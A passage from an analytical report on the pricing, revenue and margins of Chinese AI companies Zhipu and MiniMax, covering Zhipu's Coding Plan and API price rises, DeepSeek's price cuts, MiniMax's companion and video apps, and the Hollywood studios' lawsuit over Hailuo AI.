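But the plan seems an unlikely way to escape low API prices, since the heavy user in the example pays 94% less than Zhipu's already low list price. The timing doesn't fit well either, because Zhipu cut its API prices in May 2024 and didn't sell the plan until after it had released GLM-4.5. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement* attributes the rapid growth of both the API and the Coding Plan to better coding ability.

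Demand for coding agents explains the timing better. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic was selling subscriptions for up to $200 a month, and some customers were running Claude Code continuously. Zhipu had a suitable model by the end of July and was selling the plan by 18 September. Baumann presented it as a $3 alternative to Claude Max, Anthropic's $200 plan. That comparison overstates Zhipu's price advantage, because the $200 plan allowed far more use than Lite and included all of Anthropic's models. Still, it shows which customers Zhipu meant the plan to attract.

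Zhipu's API prices stayed well below Anthropic's even after Zhipu began raising them. In February 2026, Zhipu charged $1 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens for its new GLM-5, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026). Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Cheap Chinese APIs probably affected the price of Zhipu's subscription. A programmer who wanted to avoid Anthropic's prices could also use DeepSeek, which in September 2025 charged $0.56 per million tokens of new input, slightly less than GLM-4.5's $0.60. Zhipu was unlikely to win these customers with its API alone, so it needed a better offer. The price war may therefore explain why the plan cost $3 rather than, say, $20, but Zhipu would probably have sold a coding subscription even without the price war.

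### The price increases of 2026

On 12 February 2026 Zhipu raised the plan's price by at least 30% for new subscribers (Li and Cash, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*). It attributed the increase to rapid user growth. In its 2025 results, published under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu confirmed a 30% increase and said it had also ended the first-purchase discount. The end of the discount mattered more to new customers. If Lite had still cost $6 after the first month, a 30% increase would have made it $7.80, so the price of the first month would have risen by 160% from $3.

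The company has since raised the price further. An earlier version of the *Overview* page, from when GLM-5.2 was Zhipu's latest flagship model, listed a starting price of $10 a month. By the autumn it was $18, three times the regular price in September 2025. Subscribers now get a much better model, but with tighter limits.

API prices also went up with each new flagship. The table gives Zhipu's list prices in dollars per million tokens.

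| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 2.20 |
| GLM-5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 3.20 |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 1.20 | 0.24 | 4.00 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.40 | 0.26 | 4.40 |

AlgeriaTech (2026) reported that Zhipu raised prices by 8–17% when it released GLM-5.1 on 8 April, which matches the price difference between GLM-5.1 and GLM-5-Turbo. GLM-5.1 cost 30–40% more than GLM-5 and at least twice as much as GLM-4.7, the flagship at the end of 2025. Zhipu kept selling GLM-4.7 at its old price, so customers who didn't need the newest model could avoid the increase.

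AlgeriaTech attributes the increases to more expensive chips and memory, larger models, pressure from shareholders and a shortage of capacity. Zhipu's 2025 results support the last reason. The company reported that demand for computing had exceeded supply since February 2026 and that API prices were 83% higher than at the end of 2025. A company that can't serve all its customers loses little by charging more, because others will replace those who leave.

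### What customers paid per token

At its August results meeting, Zhipu said that its average API price had risen about 101% since the start of the year and that its platform was processing more than 40 times as many tokens. TMTPost's *智谱和MiniMax，进入“低价增长”时代* (2026) points out that these figures cover the whole platform over eight months in which Zhipu released several models, so they don't mean that Zhipu doubled the price of one model and then sold 40 times as much of it.

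The two figures are also hard to reconcile with Zhipu's revenue. If customers had paid twice as much per token for 40 times as many tokens, revenue would have grown about 80-fold. Cloud revenue averaged RMB27 million a month in the second half of 2025. By the end of August 2026, Zhipu's annualized revenue was just over $2 billion based on its most recent week, or about RMB1.1 billion a month. That is about 42 times the earlier average, and the increase since January is probably smaller, because revenue was already growing in late 2025.

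Average revenue per token therefore seems to have stayed about the same or fallen, even as list prices doubled. The 101% may apply only to customers who pay by the token, while the token count also includes subscriptions and free use. A shift toward cached input would also lower the average, since a million cached tokens bring in less than a fifth as much as a million new ones.

In late 2025, as in 2024, Zhipu was earning far less per token than its list prices. If its revenue in November matched the half-year's average, it earned about RMB0.2 per million tokens on the 4.2 trillion that its models processed each day. At GLM-4.7's list prices, it would have earned about RMB1 per million on the mix of tokens in the programmers' example. November's revenue was probably above the half-year average, but it would have had to be about five times that average to reach RMB1 per million.

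### Cloud revenue in 2026

Zhipu includes the Coding Plan in its "Open platform and API" revenue. In the 2025 results, it partly credits "programming subscription packages" for that line's higher gross margin, and the line's revenue equals the cloud segment's. The *Interim Results Announcement* describes the same line as "billed on a per-invocation basis", but only the API is billed that way. Many reports of Zhipu's API growth therefore include revenue from flat-fee subscriptions.

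| Cloud revenue, including subscriptions | Revenue (RMB million) | Gross margin | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 29.1 | −0.4% | 15.2% |
| Second half of 2025 | 161.3 | 22% | 30% |
| First half of 2026 | 825.2 | 24.6% | 86.5% |

The 24.6% margin comes from *Direct Drive does AI* (Lee, 2026). At that margin, Zhipu made about RMB203 million ($30 million) of gross profit from cloud sales in the first half of 2026, after almost none a year earlier. Its overall gross margin still fell from 50.0% to 26.4%, because cloud sales had a lower margin than on-premise contracts and now made up most of its revenue. If cloud sales had still earned no gross profit, the overall margin would have been about 5%. Zhipu spent RMB2,131 million on research in the same six months, more than ten times its gross profit from the cloud.

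Zhipu says its computing cost per token has fallen by 80% since the start of 2026, partly because it now runs its models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. Its cloud margin was only two or three percentage points higher than in the second half of 2025, though lower costs and rising list prices should have increased it much more. Some of the savings may have come after June. The small improvement would also make sense if revenue per token hadn't doubled.

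The accounts don't show how much of the growth came from the Coding Plan. If all 242,000 developers had paid $6 a month, the plan would have brought in about RMB10 million a month, or 7% of average monthly cloud revenue in the first half of 2026. The true share could be considerably higher, since Pro and Max cost more and new subscribers paid the higher prices. In March, Zhipu launched a second subscription, the Claw Plan, for users of the AI agent OpenClaw. It gained 400,000 subscribers in 20 days.

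But a few large API customers may matter more than the subscriptions. TMTPost reported that the investment bank Jefferies estimated that two customers each supplied more than $250 million of Zhipu's annualised revenue, together at least 31% of the total. Zhipu would need almost 1.2 million Lite subscribers at $18 a month to replace the revenue from one of these customers.

Annualised revenue grew even faster after June. According to 虎嗅, it rose from about $250 million in March to almost $1 billion in July and $1.6 billion in August. The August figure is that month's revenue multiplied by 12, so Zhipu earned about $133 million (RMB0.9 billion) that month, more than its cloud revenue for the whole first half. The figure of just over $2 billion is one week's revenue multiplied by 52. *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026), also on 虎嗅, reports that managers raised their forecast for the end of the year to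 $2.4 billion. A rate based on one month or week could drop sharply if either of the two large customers left.

### DeepSeek's price cut in September

Zhipu's shares fell 10.3% on 10 September 2026, when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash and cut its prices. They had already been falling, and by the next day they were down 33.6% for the month. Just before the cut, Jefferies had lowered its valuation of the API business from 50 to 30 times annualised revenue, while raising its forecasts of Zhipu's revenue. Investors were evidently worried about how long the growth would last even before DeepSeek cut its prices.

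Zhipu had also cut its own prices. In August it released GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that it says outperforms GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price. Alibaba released a similar model the same day, and Tencent released one later, but before DeepSeek's cut. TMTPost argues that Zhipu could lose revenue without losing customers, because a customer who moves from GLM-5.3 to the Flash model pays 90% less for the same number of tokens. Customers can also leave quite easily, because Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba all offer APIs compatible with OpenAI's. A developer only needs to change the key and server address, then test the new model.

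These cheap models also make the subscription less attractive. Lite's allowance for GLM-5.3-Flash is 146–292 million tokens a week, only about three times its allowance for GLM-5.3, although Flash's API price is a tenth of GLM-5.3's. With the same mix of tokens as before, a month's full allowance would cost about $21 to $42 through Zhipu's API. The same number of tokens would cost about $17 on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, slightly less than the $18 subscription. A programmer who uses half the allowance would pay DeepSeek about half as much, but Zhipu would still charge the full fee. The subscription remains a much better deal for people who need GLM-5.3.

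Zhipu still charged $18 for Lite in early November, after DeepSeek's cut, but it had temporarily let subscribers use more. From 3 September to 7 October, they could use GLM-5.3-Flash without limit overnight in two of Zhipu's own tools. This offer began a week before DeepSeek's cut, so it can't have been a response to it. From 25 September to 7 October, Zhipu also charged the lower, off-peak number of credits all day. That could have been a response to DeepSeek or a promotion for China's national holiday at the start of October.

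Zhipu was looking for more subscribers at the same time, and on 2 September it opened a shop on Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace, to sell the Coding Plan, according to TMTPost's *智谱MiniMax，疯狂卖Token* (2026). A computing salesperson told TMTPost that many people who ask about tokens are resellers or want free ones, and that customers are still sensitive to price. Wang Chao, the founder of a Chinese think tank, told Beijing Business Today that API revenue depends almost entirely on how good the model is. If so, Zhipu's ability to charge $18 depends mainly on how far GLM-5.3 stays ahead of cheap models, including Zhipu's own.

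## MiniMax's consumer apps and overseas revenue

MiniMax released its first consumer app, Glow, 19 months before DeepSeek-V2 went on sale. It signed its first API customer seven months after Glow came out. The company therefore had a consumer business before it had an API business that a price war could damage. The dates below come mostly from the company history in MiniMax's prospectus.

| Date | Event |
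|---|---|
| September 2022 | MiniMax sets up a Singapore subsidiary, which now runs some of its apps |
| October 2022 | Glow comes out in China |
| March 2023 | App stores remove Glow |
| May 2023 | MiniMax signs its first API customer |
| June 2023 | Talkie comes out abroad |
| September 2023 | Xingye comes out in China |
| April 2024 | MiniMax passes 10 million monthly users |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 goes on sale |
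| August 2024 | Hailuo AI, a video generator, comes out |

These dates rule out the common explanation for Talkie and Xingye, but not for Hailuo AI, which MiniMax launched three months after the first price cuts.

### Why MiniMax went abroad

Glow, a role-play app, had about 100,000 users by the end of 2022. App stores removed it in March 2023 without official explanation, according to KrASIA's *Talkie's global traction puts MiniMax in AI's top tier, but risks loom*, an article translated from the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Many MiniMax employees and others in the industry believed the reason was sexual content, which the app did little to moderate. One MiniMax product manager said 80% of users had created "borderline or explicit adult content" with their characters. China's licensing rules for AI services were not yet in force, so it isn't clear which rule Glow might have broken.

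Talkie came out abroad three months later. KrASIA reports that MiniMax focused on foreign markets because the rules there were less strict. When the company returned to the Chinese market with Xingye, it had to install a strict filter for sensitive language to get a licence. The product manager said that if users wanted to vent or swear, the character just told them to "stay positive". Xingye did not meet MiniMax's expectations in China.

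Regulation probably wasn't the only reason MiniMax went abroad. It set up its Singapore subsidiary a month before it released Glow, and the prospectus describes the subsidiary's business as operating apps. If that was the subsidiary's purpose from the start, MiniMax intended to sell apps abroad before it had any trouble with Glow. But this evidence is fairly weak, because Chinese start-ups also open Singapore companies for other reasons, such as paying foreign suppliers. Glow's removal may have had less to do with the decision to go abroad than with the decision to release Talkie there before its Chinese version.

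### How Talkie and Xingye earn money

Talkie and Xingye are free to use, but people can subscribe for extra features or buy credits for virtual items. MiniMax also sells advertising in the apps, partly through a mediation platform, which offers each slot to several ad networks. MiniMax earns money when a user views or clicks on an ad.

The table combines revenue figures from the *Financial Information* chapter of MiniMax's draft prospectus with user numbers from the summary. The average payment excludes advertising.

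| Talkie and Xingye | 2023 | 2024 | First nine months of 2024 | First nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising ($ million) | 0 | 14.6 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Subscriptions ($ million) | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Credits ($ million) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Total revenue ($ million) | 0.76 | 19.5 | 13.5 | 18.8 |
| Average monthly users (million) | 2.9 | 14.7 | 12.4 | 20.1 |
| Paying users | 119,700 | 585,500 | 489,100 | 1,390,400 |
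| Average payment per paying user | $6 | $8 | $7 | $5 |

Advertising brought in three-quarters of the apps' revenue in 2024. KrASIA wrongly reported that Talkie relied mainly on subscriptions and purchases. It also cited a forecast that MiniMax would earn $70 million that year, more than double the actual $30.5 million. The article's anonymous sources were clearly unreliable about revenue, though they may still be right about Glow.

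In the first nine months of 2025, Talkie and Xingye earned about $104 a month for every 1,000 monthly users, $62 from advertising and $42 from users. A year earlier they had earned $121, including $89 from advertising. Fewer than 7% of users paid anything in the 2025 period.

ChinaTalk attributes the fall in average payments to MiniMax's pursuit of a larger, price-sensitive international audience. The United States, the Philippines and Mexico have the most Talkie users, according to the data company Sensor Tower. A shift toward poorer countries would also explain the drop in advertising revenue per user, because advertisers usually pay less to reach people with less to spend.

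The apps were also growing more slowly by 2025. They earned $5.9 million in the last quarter of 2024 and an average of $6.3 million a quarter over the next nine months. This comparison somewhat understates their growth, because advertisers tend to spend heavily before Christmas.

MiniMax's largest customer paid it $9.4 million in 2024. That was more than the $8.7 million its whole enterprise line earned, so the customer almost certainly paid for advertising. If it bought nothing else, it supplied 64% of the year's advertising revenue.

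The price war could have hurt Talkie indirectly by making it cheaper for others to run a similar app. Suppose a user exchanges 300 messages a month with a character, and the model reads 2,000 tokens of earlier conversation and writes 100 tokens each time. A rival without its own model would have paid about $0.44 a month for this user with GLM-3-Turbo before Zhipu's price cut, but $0.09 with DeepSeek-V2. Talkie earned about $0.11 per user a month in 2024. With similar revenue, a rival could hardly have covered its costs using GLM-3-Turbo but might just have done so using DeepSeek-V2. Competitors didn't do much damage at first. KrASIA reported that no other Chinese companion app, including ByteDance's Maoxiang, had matched Talkie's reach abroad.

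### Why Hailuo AI faced less pressure on prices

Hailuo AI turns text or an image into a short video. Users pay for a subscription or buy credits, and the app earned $2.3 million in 2024 and $17.5 million in the first nine months of 2025. Subscriptions made up 81% of the 2025 revenue. The app had 5.6 million monthly users, about a quarter as many as Talkie and Xingye, but earned nearly as much. Its 311,100 paying users spent an average of $56 each.

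MiniMax's app revenue rose by $24.5 million between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. Hailuo accounted for 71% of the increase, and Talkie and Xingye together accounted for 21%.

DeepSeek's price cuts had little direct effect on video because DeepSeek sold only text, which can't replace a video clip. The methods that lowered DeepSeek's costs also don't transfer easily to video. DeepSeek-V2 saved money largely by shrinking the key-value cache, its stored record of earlier text. Most video models work by diffusion, which starts with random noise and refines the whole clip over many steps. This takes a great deal of computing, which a smaller text cache doesn't reduce.

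Prices for AI video also fell in 2025. Google charged developers $0.75 per second for its Veo 3 model in July and $0.40 in September, which cut the price of an eight-second clip by 47%, from $6 to $3.20. In October, OpenAI charged $0.10 per second for the basic version of Sora 2, or $0.80 for an eight-second clip. That month MiniMax released Hailuo 2.3, a video model with a faster version that the company said could halve the cost of making videos in bulk.

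MiniMax earned far less per video than these prices. Its models had generated more than 600 million videos by the end of 2025, according to its annual report. Hailuo had earned $19.8 million by September. Even if all of MiniMax's app revenue in the last quarter came from Hailuo, its total by the end of the year would be $34.9 million, or about 6 cents per video. Some API customers also made videos, and their payments count as enterprise revenue, so the true average is probably somewhat higher. But many people evidently made videos for free or at a large discount.

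The average payment for Hailuo rose from $36 in 2024 to $56 in 2025. The 2024 figure covers at most five months and the 2025 figure covers nine, so the increase may reflect users paying for more months rather than higher prices.

MiniMax's general assistant, also called MiniMax, did much worse. It competed directly with free chatbots such as ByteDance's Doubao and, later, DeepSeek's. The assistant brought in no revenue until 2025 and only $0.76 million in the first nine months of that year. Its monthly users fell from 2.2 million to 1.4 million over the same period. MiniMax's consumer business did well where DeepSeek had no competing product, which somewhat supports the idea that competition shaped what the company sold.

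The price war is still unlikely to have led MiniMax to build Hailuo, because three months is very little time to design and train a video model and build an app around it. MiniMax had been developing audio models since 2022, and OpenAI had drawn attention to AI video by showing its first Sora model in February 2024. Lower prices for text models may have encouraged MiniMax to put more money into Hailuo after the launch, but its accounts don't break down research spending by product.

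### Where the overseas money came from

MiniMax earned 73.1% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, up from 19.2% in 2023.

| Revenue by country ($ million) | 2023 | 2024 | First nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 2.8 | 9.2 | 14.4 |
| Singapore | 0.001 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| United States | 0.6 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| Other countries | 0.1 | 4.9 | 15.1 |
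| Share from outside mainland China | 19.2% | 69.8% | 73.1% |

MiniMax's apps were already international in 2023, but most of the company's revenue that year came from enterprise customers in China, which kept its overall overseas share low. The jump in that share in the year of the price war therefore doesn't necessarily mean that MiniMax went abroad to escape it. MiniMax reports overseas enterprise revenue of $0.1 million for the first nine months of 2024 and $7.8 million for the same months of 2025. Subtracting those amounts from total overseas revenue gives the apps' overseas revenue. The 2023 figures in the table are based on the assumption that all enterprise customers were Chinese, which is probably close to the truth.

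| App revenue ($ million) | 2023 | First nine months of 2024 | First nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside mainland China | 0.7 | 12.6 | 31.2 |
| Mainland China | 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Share from outside mainland China | 87% | 93% | 82% |

MiniMax's apps already earned almost all their revenue abroad in 2023. After the price war began, their revenue grew about sevenfold in China and about two and a half times elsewhere, so the company was probably not escaping Chinese competition.

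Singapore's share of MiniMax's revenue is weak evidence of where its users live. In the first nine months of 2024, MiniMax recorded $7.7 million of revenue in Singapore, but users of all its apps worldwide paid only $3.6 million. At least half of the Singapore revenue must therefore have come from advertising. The company that paid for it was probably based in Singapore, but the people who saw the advertisements could have been anywhere.

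The three plausible explanations for the overseas business don't apply equally to every app. Regulation is the strongest explanation for Talkie, since Glow had disappeared from Chinese app stores and Xingye had to filter what its characters said. Foreign customers' willingness to pay probably matters more for Hailuo, whose users spend about ten times as much as Talkie's. It explains little about Talkie, because most of its users pay nothing and the rest paid about $5 each in nine months.

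Being removed from Chinese price competition explains little about the apps, because their users don't pay by the token. KrASIA reported that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, spoke to employees in spring 2024 about moving into Southeast Asia. The reasons a source gave were crowded English-speaking markets, cheaper marketing and the popularity of games in which players look after a character, and did not include API prices in China.

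### What the apps cost to run and promote

An ordinary app costs very little more to run when another person joins, but an AI app needs computing power for every reply and video. In Beijing Business Today, Li Di of Nextie argued that expensive computing makes it hard for consumer AI products to earn more from each user than it costs to serve them.

MiniMax's apps barely covered their running costs in the first nine months of 2025, earning $153 a month per 1,000 users and costing $146, a gross margin of 4.7%. A year earlier, they had earned $103 and cost $127. The cost per user rose, probably because more people were making videos, but revenue per user rose faster.

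MiniMax also pays app stores and other sales channels a commission on its consumer apps. The commission came to 29% of what users paid in 2023, close to the 30% that Apple and Google commonly charge, and fell to 9% in the first nine months of 2025. Hailuo is available on a website as well as in an app, so many of its subscribers probably paid MiniMax directly.

MiniMax spent more on finding users than on serving them. It spent $84.9 million on promotion in 2024, almost four times its app revenue, and gained 104 million new app users, at about $0.81 each. Talkie brought in an average of $0.11 per user a month, so a user would have to stay for more than seven months to cover that amount, before any computing costs. Most people don't stay that long. Talkie and Xingye gained 86 million users in 2024 but averaged only 15 million users a month.

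MiniMax then cut its marketing. Selling costs fell 40.3% in 2025, from $87.0 million to $51.9 million. ChinaTalk describes a 90% cut in marketing spending in the first nine months of 2025, but the accounts show selling costs down 26.3% and promotion costs down 30.6%. Selling costs fell most steeply right after the last quarter of 2024, from $33.6 million in that quarter to an average of $13.1 million a quarter over the next nine months.

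MiniMax says it could spend less on promotion because users were finding its apps on their own or through friends. The user numbers support this for Hailuo, which gained 36.6 million users in the first nine months of 2025, but Talkie and Xingye gained 51.0 million, 7% fewer than a year earlier. Promotion cost $0.37 per new app user over those months, less than half the 2024 figure.

### The risks of companion apps

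MiniMax's dependence on Talkie worried some of its employees. One told KrASIA that the app was the company's "heartbeat" and that relying so heavily on one source of revenue was risky. Talkie and Xingye supplied 64% of MiniMax's revenue in 2024. Managers were concerned that the United States might ban Talkie, so they kept a low profile for the app there and put more resources into controlling its content.

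Chen reported in *Chinese-owned Character.AI rival vanishes* that Talkie had been unavailable on Apple's US App Store for at least six days. MiniMax blamed unspecified "technical reasons". Americans could still download the app from Google Play, and existing users could keep using it. The incident still showed how easily another company could cut Talkie off from new customers.

American states have since begun to regulate chatbots. In its prospectus, MiniMax lists laws in California, New York, Maine and Utah, whose requirements include repeatedly telling users that they are talking to an AI and preventing harmful content about self-harm. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, includes protections for minors and lets individuals sue for damages. MiniMax said Talkie already complied with the other three states' laws in all important respects and that the company would finish the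 changes for California by the end of 2025. It expected some extra cost but no serious harm to its business.

The accounts don't show how a stricter rule would affect Talkie's revenue. An app that earns most of its money from advertising needs people to spend a lot of time in it, and repeated warnings or limits on young users could reduce that time. ChinaTalk found that MiniMax acknowledged the legal risks in its prospectus but was otherwise remarkably cheerful about a future in which everyone has an AI companion.

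### The Hollywood studios' lawsuit

On 16 September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a federal court in California over Hailuo AI. According to the complaint, as described in *MiniMax Faces Hollywood Lawsuit Amid Rapid Global Expansion, IPO Ambitions* (zhangxinyue, 2025), the studios had sent MiniMax letters earlier that year demanding that it stop using their characters, but MiniMax ignored the letters.

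The studios' two main claims of direct infringement are that MiniMax copied their films to train its models and that Hailuo produces near-perfect copies of their characters. They also accuse MiniMax of helping its users infringe. The law firm Offit Kurman notes that MiniMax's promotional material included clips of the studios' characters. MiniMax also sponsored tutorials that taught people to make similar videos, including one of Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park.

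MiniMax denies the claims. It argues that Hailuo only produces what users ask for, so MiniMax does not choose to copy anything. The company also says that Hailuo is a general tool with lawful uses and that MiniMax does not profit directly from any infringement. The tutorials and promotional clips could weaken this defence considerably, because MiniMax, not a user, would have chosen the characters in them.

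MiniMax estimates in its prospectus that the worst outcome would be $75 million in damages. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes, and the studios listed about 500 registered films and programmes. MiniMax's directors consider that outcome extremely unlikely, partly because the same character appears in many of the listed works. The sum is larger than the $53.1 million that MiniMax's apps earned in 2025, but only about 7% of the $1.05 billion in cash and investments the company held at the end of that year.

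A court order against Hailuo could be worse for MiniMax than the damages, because Hailuo brought in a third of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. An order to block particular characters would probably cost the company little, and MiniMax says courts generally prefer such narrow orders. But the studios also object to the use of their films to train models. If a court ordered MiniMax to stop using those models, the company might have to build new ones.

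In December 2025 the judge, Stanley Blumenfeld Jr., threatened to dismiss the studios' copyright lawsuit because of a delay. The studios replied that formally delivering the complaint to companies in China and Singapore could take 8 to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). The case continued, and two companies behind Hailuo, one in Shanghai and one in Singapore, then asked the judge to dismiss it on other grounds.

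On 22 May 2026, Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case. The companies had argued that an American court had no authority over them, but Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reported that he found the Shanghai company's US trademark filings to be a sufficient connection. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) says he also allowed the claims about both training and output to go ahead. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Blumenfeld therefore did not decide whether MiniMax had infringed copyright or owed damages.

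### App revenue in the first half of 2026

MiniMax's app revenue doubled to $42.6 million in the first half of 2026, from $21.2 million a year earlier. It was also a third higher than in the second half of 2025, so the apps kept growing despite the lawsuit and the smaller marketing budget. But their share of MiniMax's revenue fell from 69.7% to 36.6%, because revenue from the API and other enterprise services grew eightfold to $73.9 million, as TechNode reported.

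## MiniMax's API business

MiniMax's revenue from enterprise customers roughly tripled in 2024, the year the price war began, and tripled again in 2025. MiniMax reports API sales within this revenue, together with custom arrangements and licences. The company turned to consumer apps and also competed on API pricing, though China Innovation Watch describes it as having turned to apps "rather than competing on API pricing". The enterprise line earned most of the gross profit.

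### More customers, smaller bills

The figures below come from MiniMax's draft prospectus.

| Enterprise line | 2023 | 2024 | First nine months of 2024 | First nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ million) | 2.7 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 15.4 |
| Share of total revenue | 78.1% | 28.6% | 30.5% | 28.9% |
| Paying customers | about 100 | about 700 | about 400 | about 2,500 |
| Average spending | $27,020 | $12,454 | $14,813 | $6,167 |

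The API business's share of MiniMax's revenue fell sharply in 2024 because app revenue grew even faster. The last figure for average customer spending covers only nine months, so it overstates the drop. At the same pace, the average customer would have spent about $8,200 over a full year.

MiniMax says its average revenue per paying customer fell because it was adding smaller customers, and its figures are consistent with that. Between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, it gained about 2,100 paying customers and $9.5 million of revenue. If the original 400 had spent as much as before, the new ones would have spent about $4,500 each, enough to bring the average down to $6,167. Older customers may also have been paying less per token, but the accounts don't separate the two effects.

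MiniMax's early API customers were mostly internet companies in fields such as online content, office software, recruitment and digital reading, according to 虎嗅. One of the larger names is DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app, which also buys from Zhipu. Alibaba indirectly owns 11.36% of MiniMax, so DingTalk isn't an entirely independent customer.

It is hard to tell how much MiniMax still depended on a few buyers in 2025. Its largest customer paid $7.8 million in the first nine months, and the next four paid a total of $3.7 million. If the largest customer bought advertising, as the largest one almost certainly did in 2024, the next four supplied at most a quarter of enterprise revenue. If it bought API access, it alone supplied about half of that revenue.

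Most of the growth came from abroad, where MiniMax had earned almost nothing from enterprise customers a year earlier. Revenue from Chinese customers rose only from about $5.8 million to $7.6 million between the two nine-month periods. This partly supports the common account, because MiniMax's API sales grew slowly in China, where the price war was taking place. But MiniMax classifies customers by where they are incorporated, so a Chinese developer that buys through a Singapore company counts as foreign.

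### How the API paid for the apps

MiniMax reports a gross margin of 69.4% for its API business in the Financial Information section of its draft prospectus, along with the costs used to calculate it. China Innovation Watch and others have quoted this figure correctly.

| First nine months of 2025 | Revenue ($ million) | Direct cost ($ million) | Gross profit ($ million) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
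| Enterprise line | 15.4 | 4.7 | 10.7 | 69.4% |
| Apps | 38.0 | 36.2 | 1.8 | 4.7% |
| Whole company | 53.4 | 41.0 | 12.5 | 23.3% |

Revenue and the two headline margins alone give the same result. The company's gross profit was 23.3% of its $53.4 million revenue, or about $12.5 million. The enterprise line's gross profit was 69.4% of its $15.4 million revenue, or $10.7 million, which is 86% of the total. The apps made the remaining $1.8 million, about 5% of their revenue.

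The split was even more lopsided in 2024, when the enterprise line made a gross profit of $5.5 million and the apps made a gross loss of $1.8 million. The apps brought in most of MiniMax's revenue, but API access and licensing produced most of its gross profit, and the apps were only starting to cover their running costs. Neither business made nearly enough to pay for research, which cost $180 million in the first nine months of 2025.

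The price war seems to have done limited damage to MiniMax's enterprise margin, which fell from 75.1% in 2023 to 63.2% in 2024 but had stopped falling by the end of that year. Subtracting the nine-month figures from the annual ones gives a margin of 65% for the last quarter of 2024, when Zhipu's cloud segment was making a gross loss.

### What MiniMax charged for text

MiniMax did not announce price cuts in the first weeks of the price war, but by 2025 its list prices were close to DeepSeek's. The table shows launch prices in dollars per million tokens and what the insurer from the earlier examples would pay for 90 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. It includes Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for comparison.

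| Model | Launch | Input | Output | Insurer's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | 0.20 | 1.10 | $29 |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 0.40 | 2.20 | $58 |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | 0.30 | 1.20 | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 3.00 | 15.00 | $420 |

When Text-01 came out, the insurer would have paid DeepSeek about $15 a month for V3. A few weeks later, DeepSeek's introductory offer ended and the same work would have cost about $36, more than MiniMax charged. MiniMax's reasoning model, M1, cost $58, compared with about $72 for DeepSeek's R1. MiniMax was therefore selling text at price-war prices even though it also sold consumer apps.

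MiniMax compared M2 with a more expensive competitor, claiming that it rivalled Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 8% of the cost, according to China Innovation Watch. The 8% matches the models' output prices, $1.20 for M2 and $15 for Claude. M2's input price was 10% of Claude's, and the insurer would pay about 9% as much overall.

This compares prices per token, but the cost of a job also depends on how many tokens the model uses. If M2 needed twice as many tokens as Claude to fix the same bug, the customer would save about 81% instead of 91%. The claim that M2 performed as well as Claude rests on MiniMax's own tests. Even so, M2 could do a fair amount of extra work and still cost a programmer less than Claude.

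### Why the margin was so much higher than Zhipu's

Zhipu's cloud segment had a slightly negative gross margin in the first half of 2025, while MiniMax's enterprise business had a gross margin of more than two-thirds in the first nine months of the year. This gap of 70 percentage points needs explaining because both companies were selling text models in the same market at low prices.

Part of the gap in margins comes from how the two companies group their revenue. MiniMax's enterprise line includes licences, which resemble the high-margin on-premise contracts that Zhipu reports separately. MiniMax doesn't disclose how much of the line's revenue comes from licences. If licences had brought in a third of that revenue at no direct cost, the margin on the rest would have been 54%. Custom arrangements probably also earn more than ordinary API calls, since customers who reserve computing capacity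 pay for reliability as well as tokens.

The companies also seem to treat wages differently. MiniMax recorded no labour in its direct costs in 2023 or 2024, and only $0.6 million across the whole company in the first nine months of 2025. Nearly all its direct costs were for computing and app-store commissions. Zhipu's cloud segment had at least RMB12.2 million of costs other than rented computing in the second half of 2024. Without them, its margin for that half-year would have been at least 29% instead of minus 11.7%. Some of those costs may have been depreciation on Zhipu's own servers, which is a computing cost, so excluding them all is probably too generous to Zhipu. The adjustment still suggests that accounting could explain much of the gap.

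MiniMax also has to divide its computing costs between the API and the apps, which run on the same family of models. The apps' direct costs were almost eight times the enterprise line's, so moving a tenth of them to the enterprise line would cut its margin from 69.4% to 46% and raise the apps' margin from 4.7% to 14%. There is no evidence that MiniMax divided the costs unfairly, but the prospectus doesn't explain the method in enough detail to check.

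Speech and video models may also have helped the API business. The Open Platform sells access to both, and like Hailuo, they faced little direct competition from DeepSeek. MiniMax doesn't break down API revenue by type of model, so the size of any effect is unknown.

China Innovation Watch gives most of the credit to MiniMax's model designs. Like DeepSeek, MiniMax adopted mixture-of-experts early, and it also changed how its models handle long texts. In standard attention, the work per token grows with the length of the text. Most layers of Text-01 and M1 instead use lightning attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work per token in those layers stays about the same throughout a long document.

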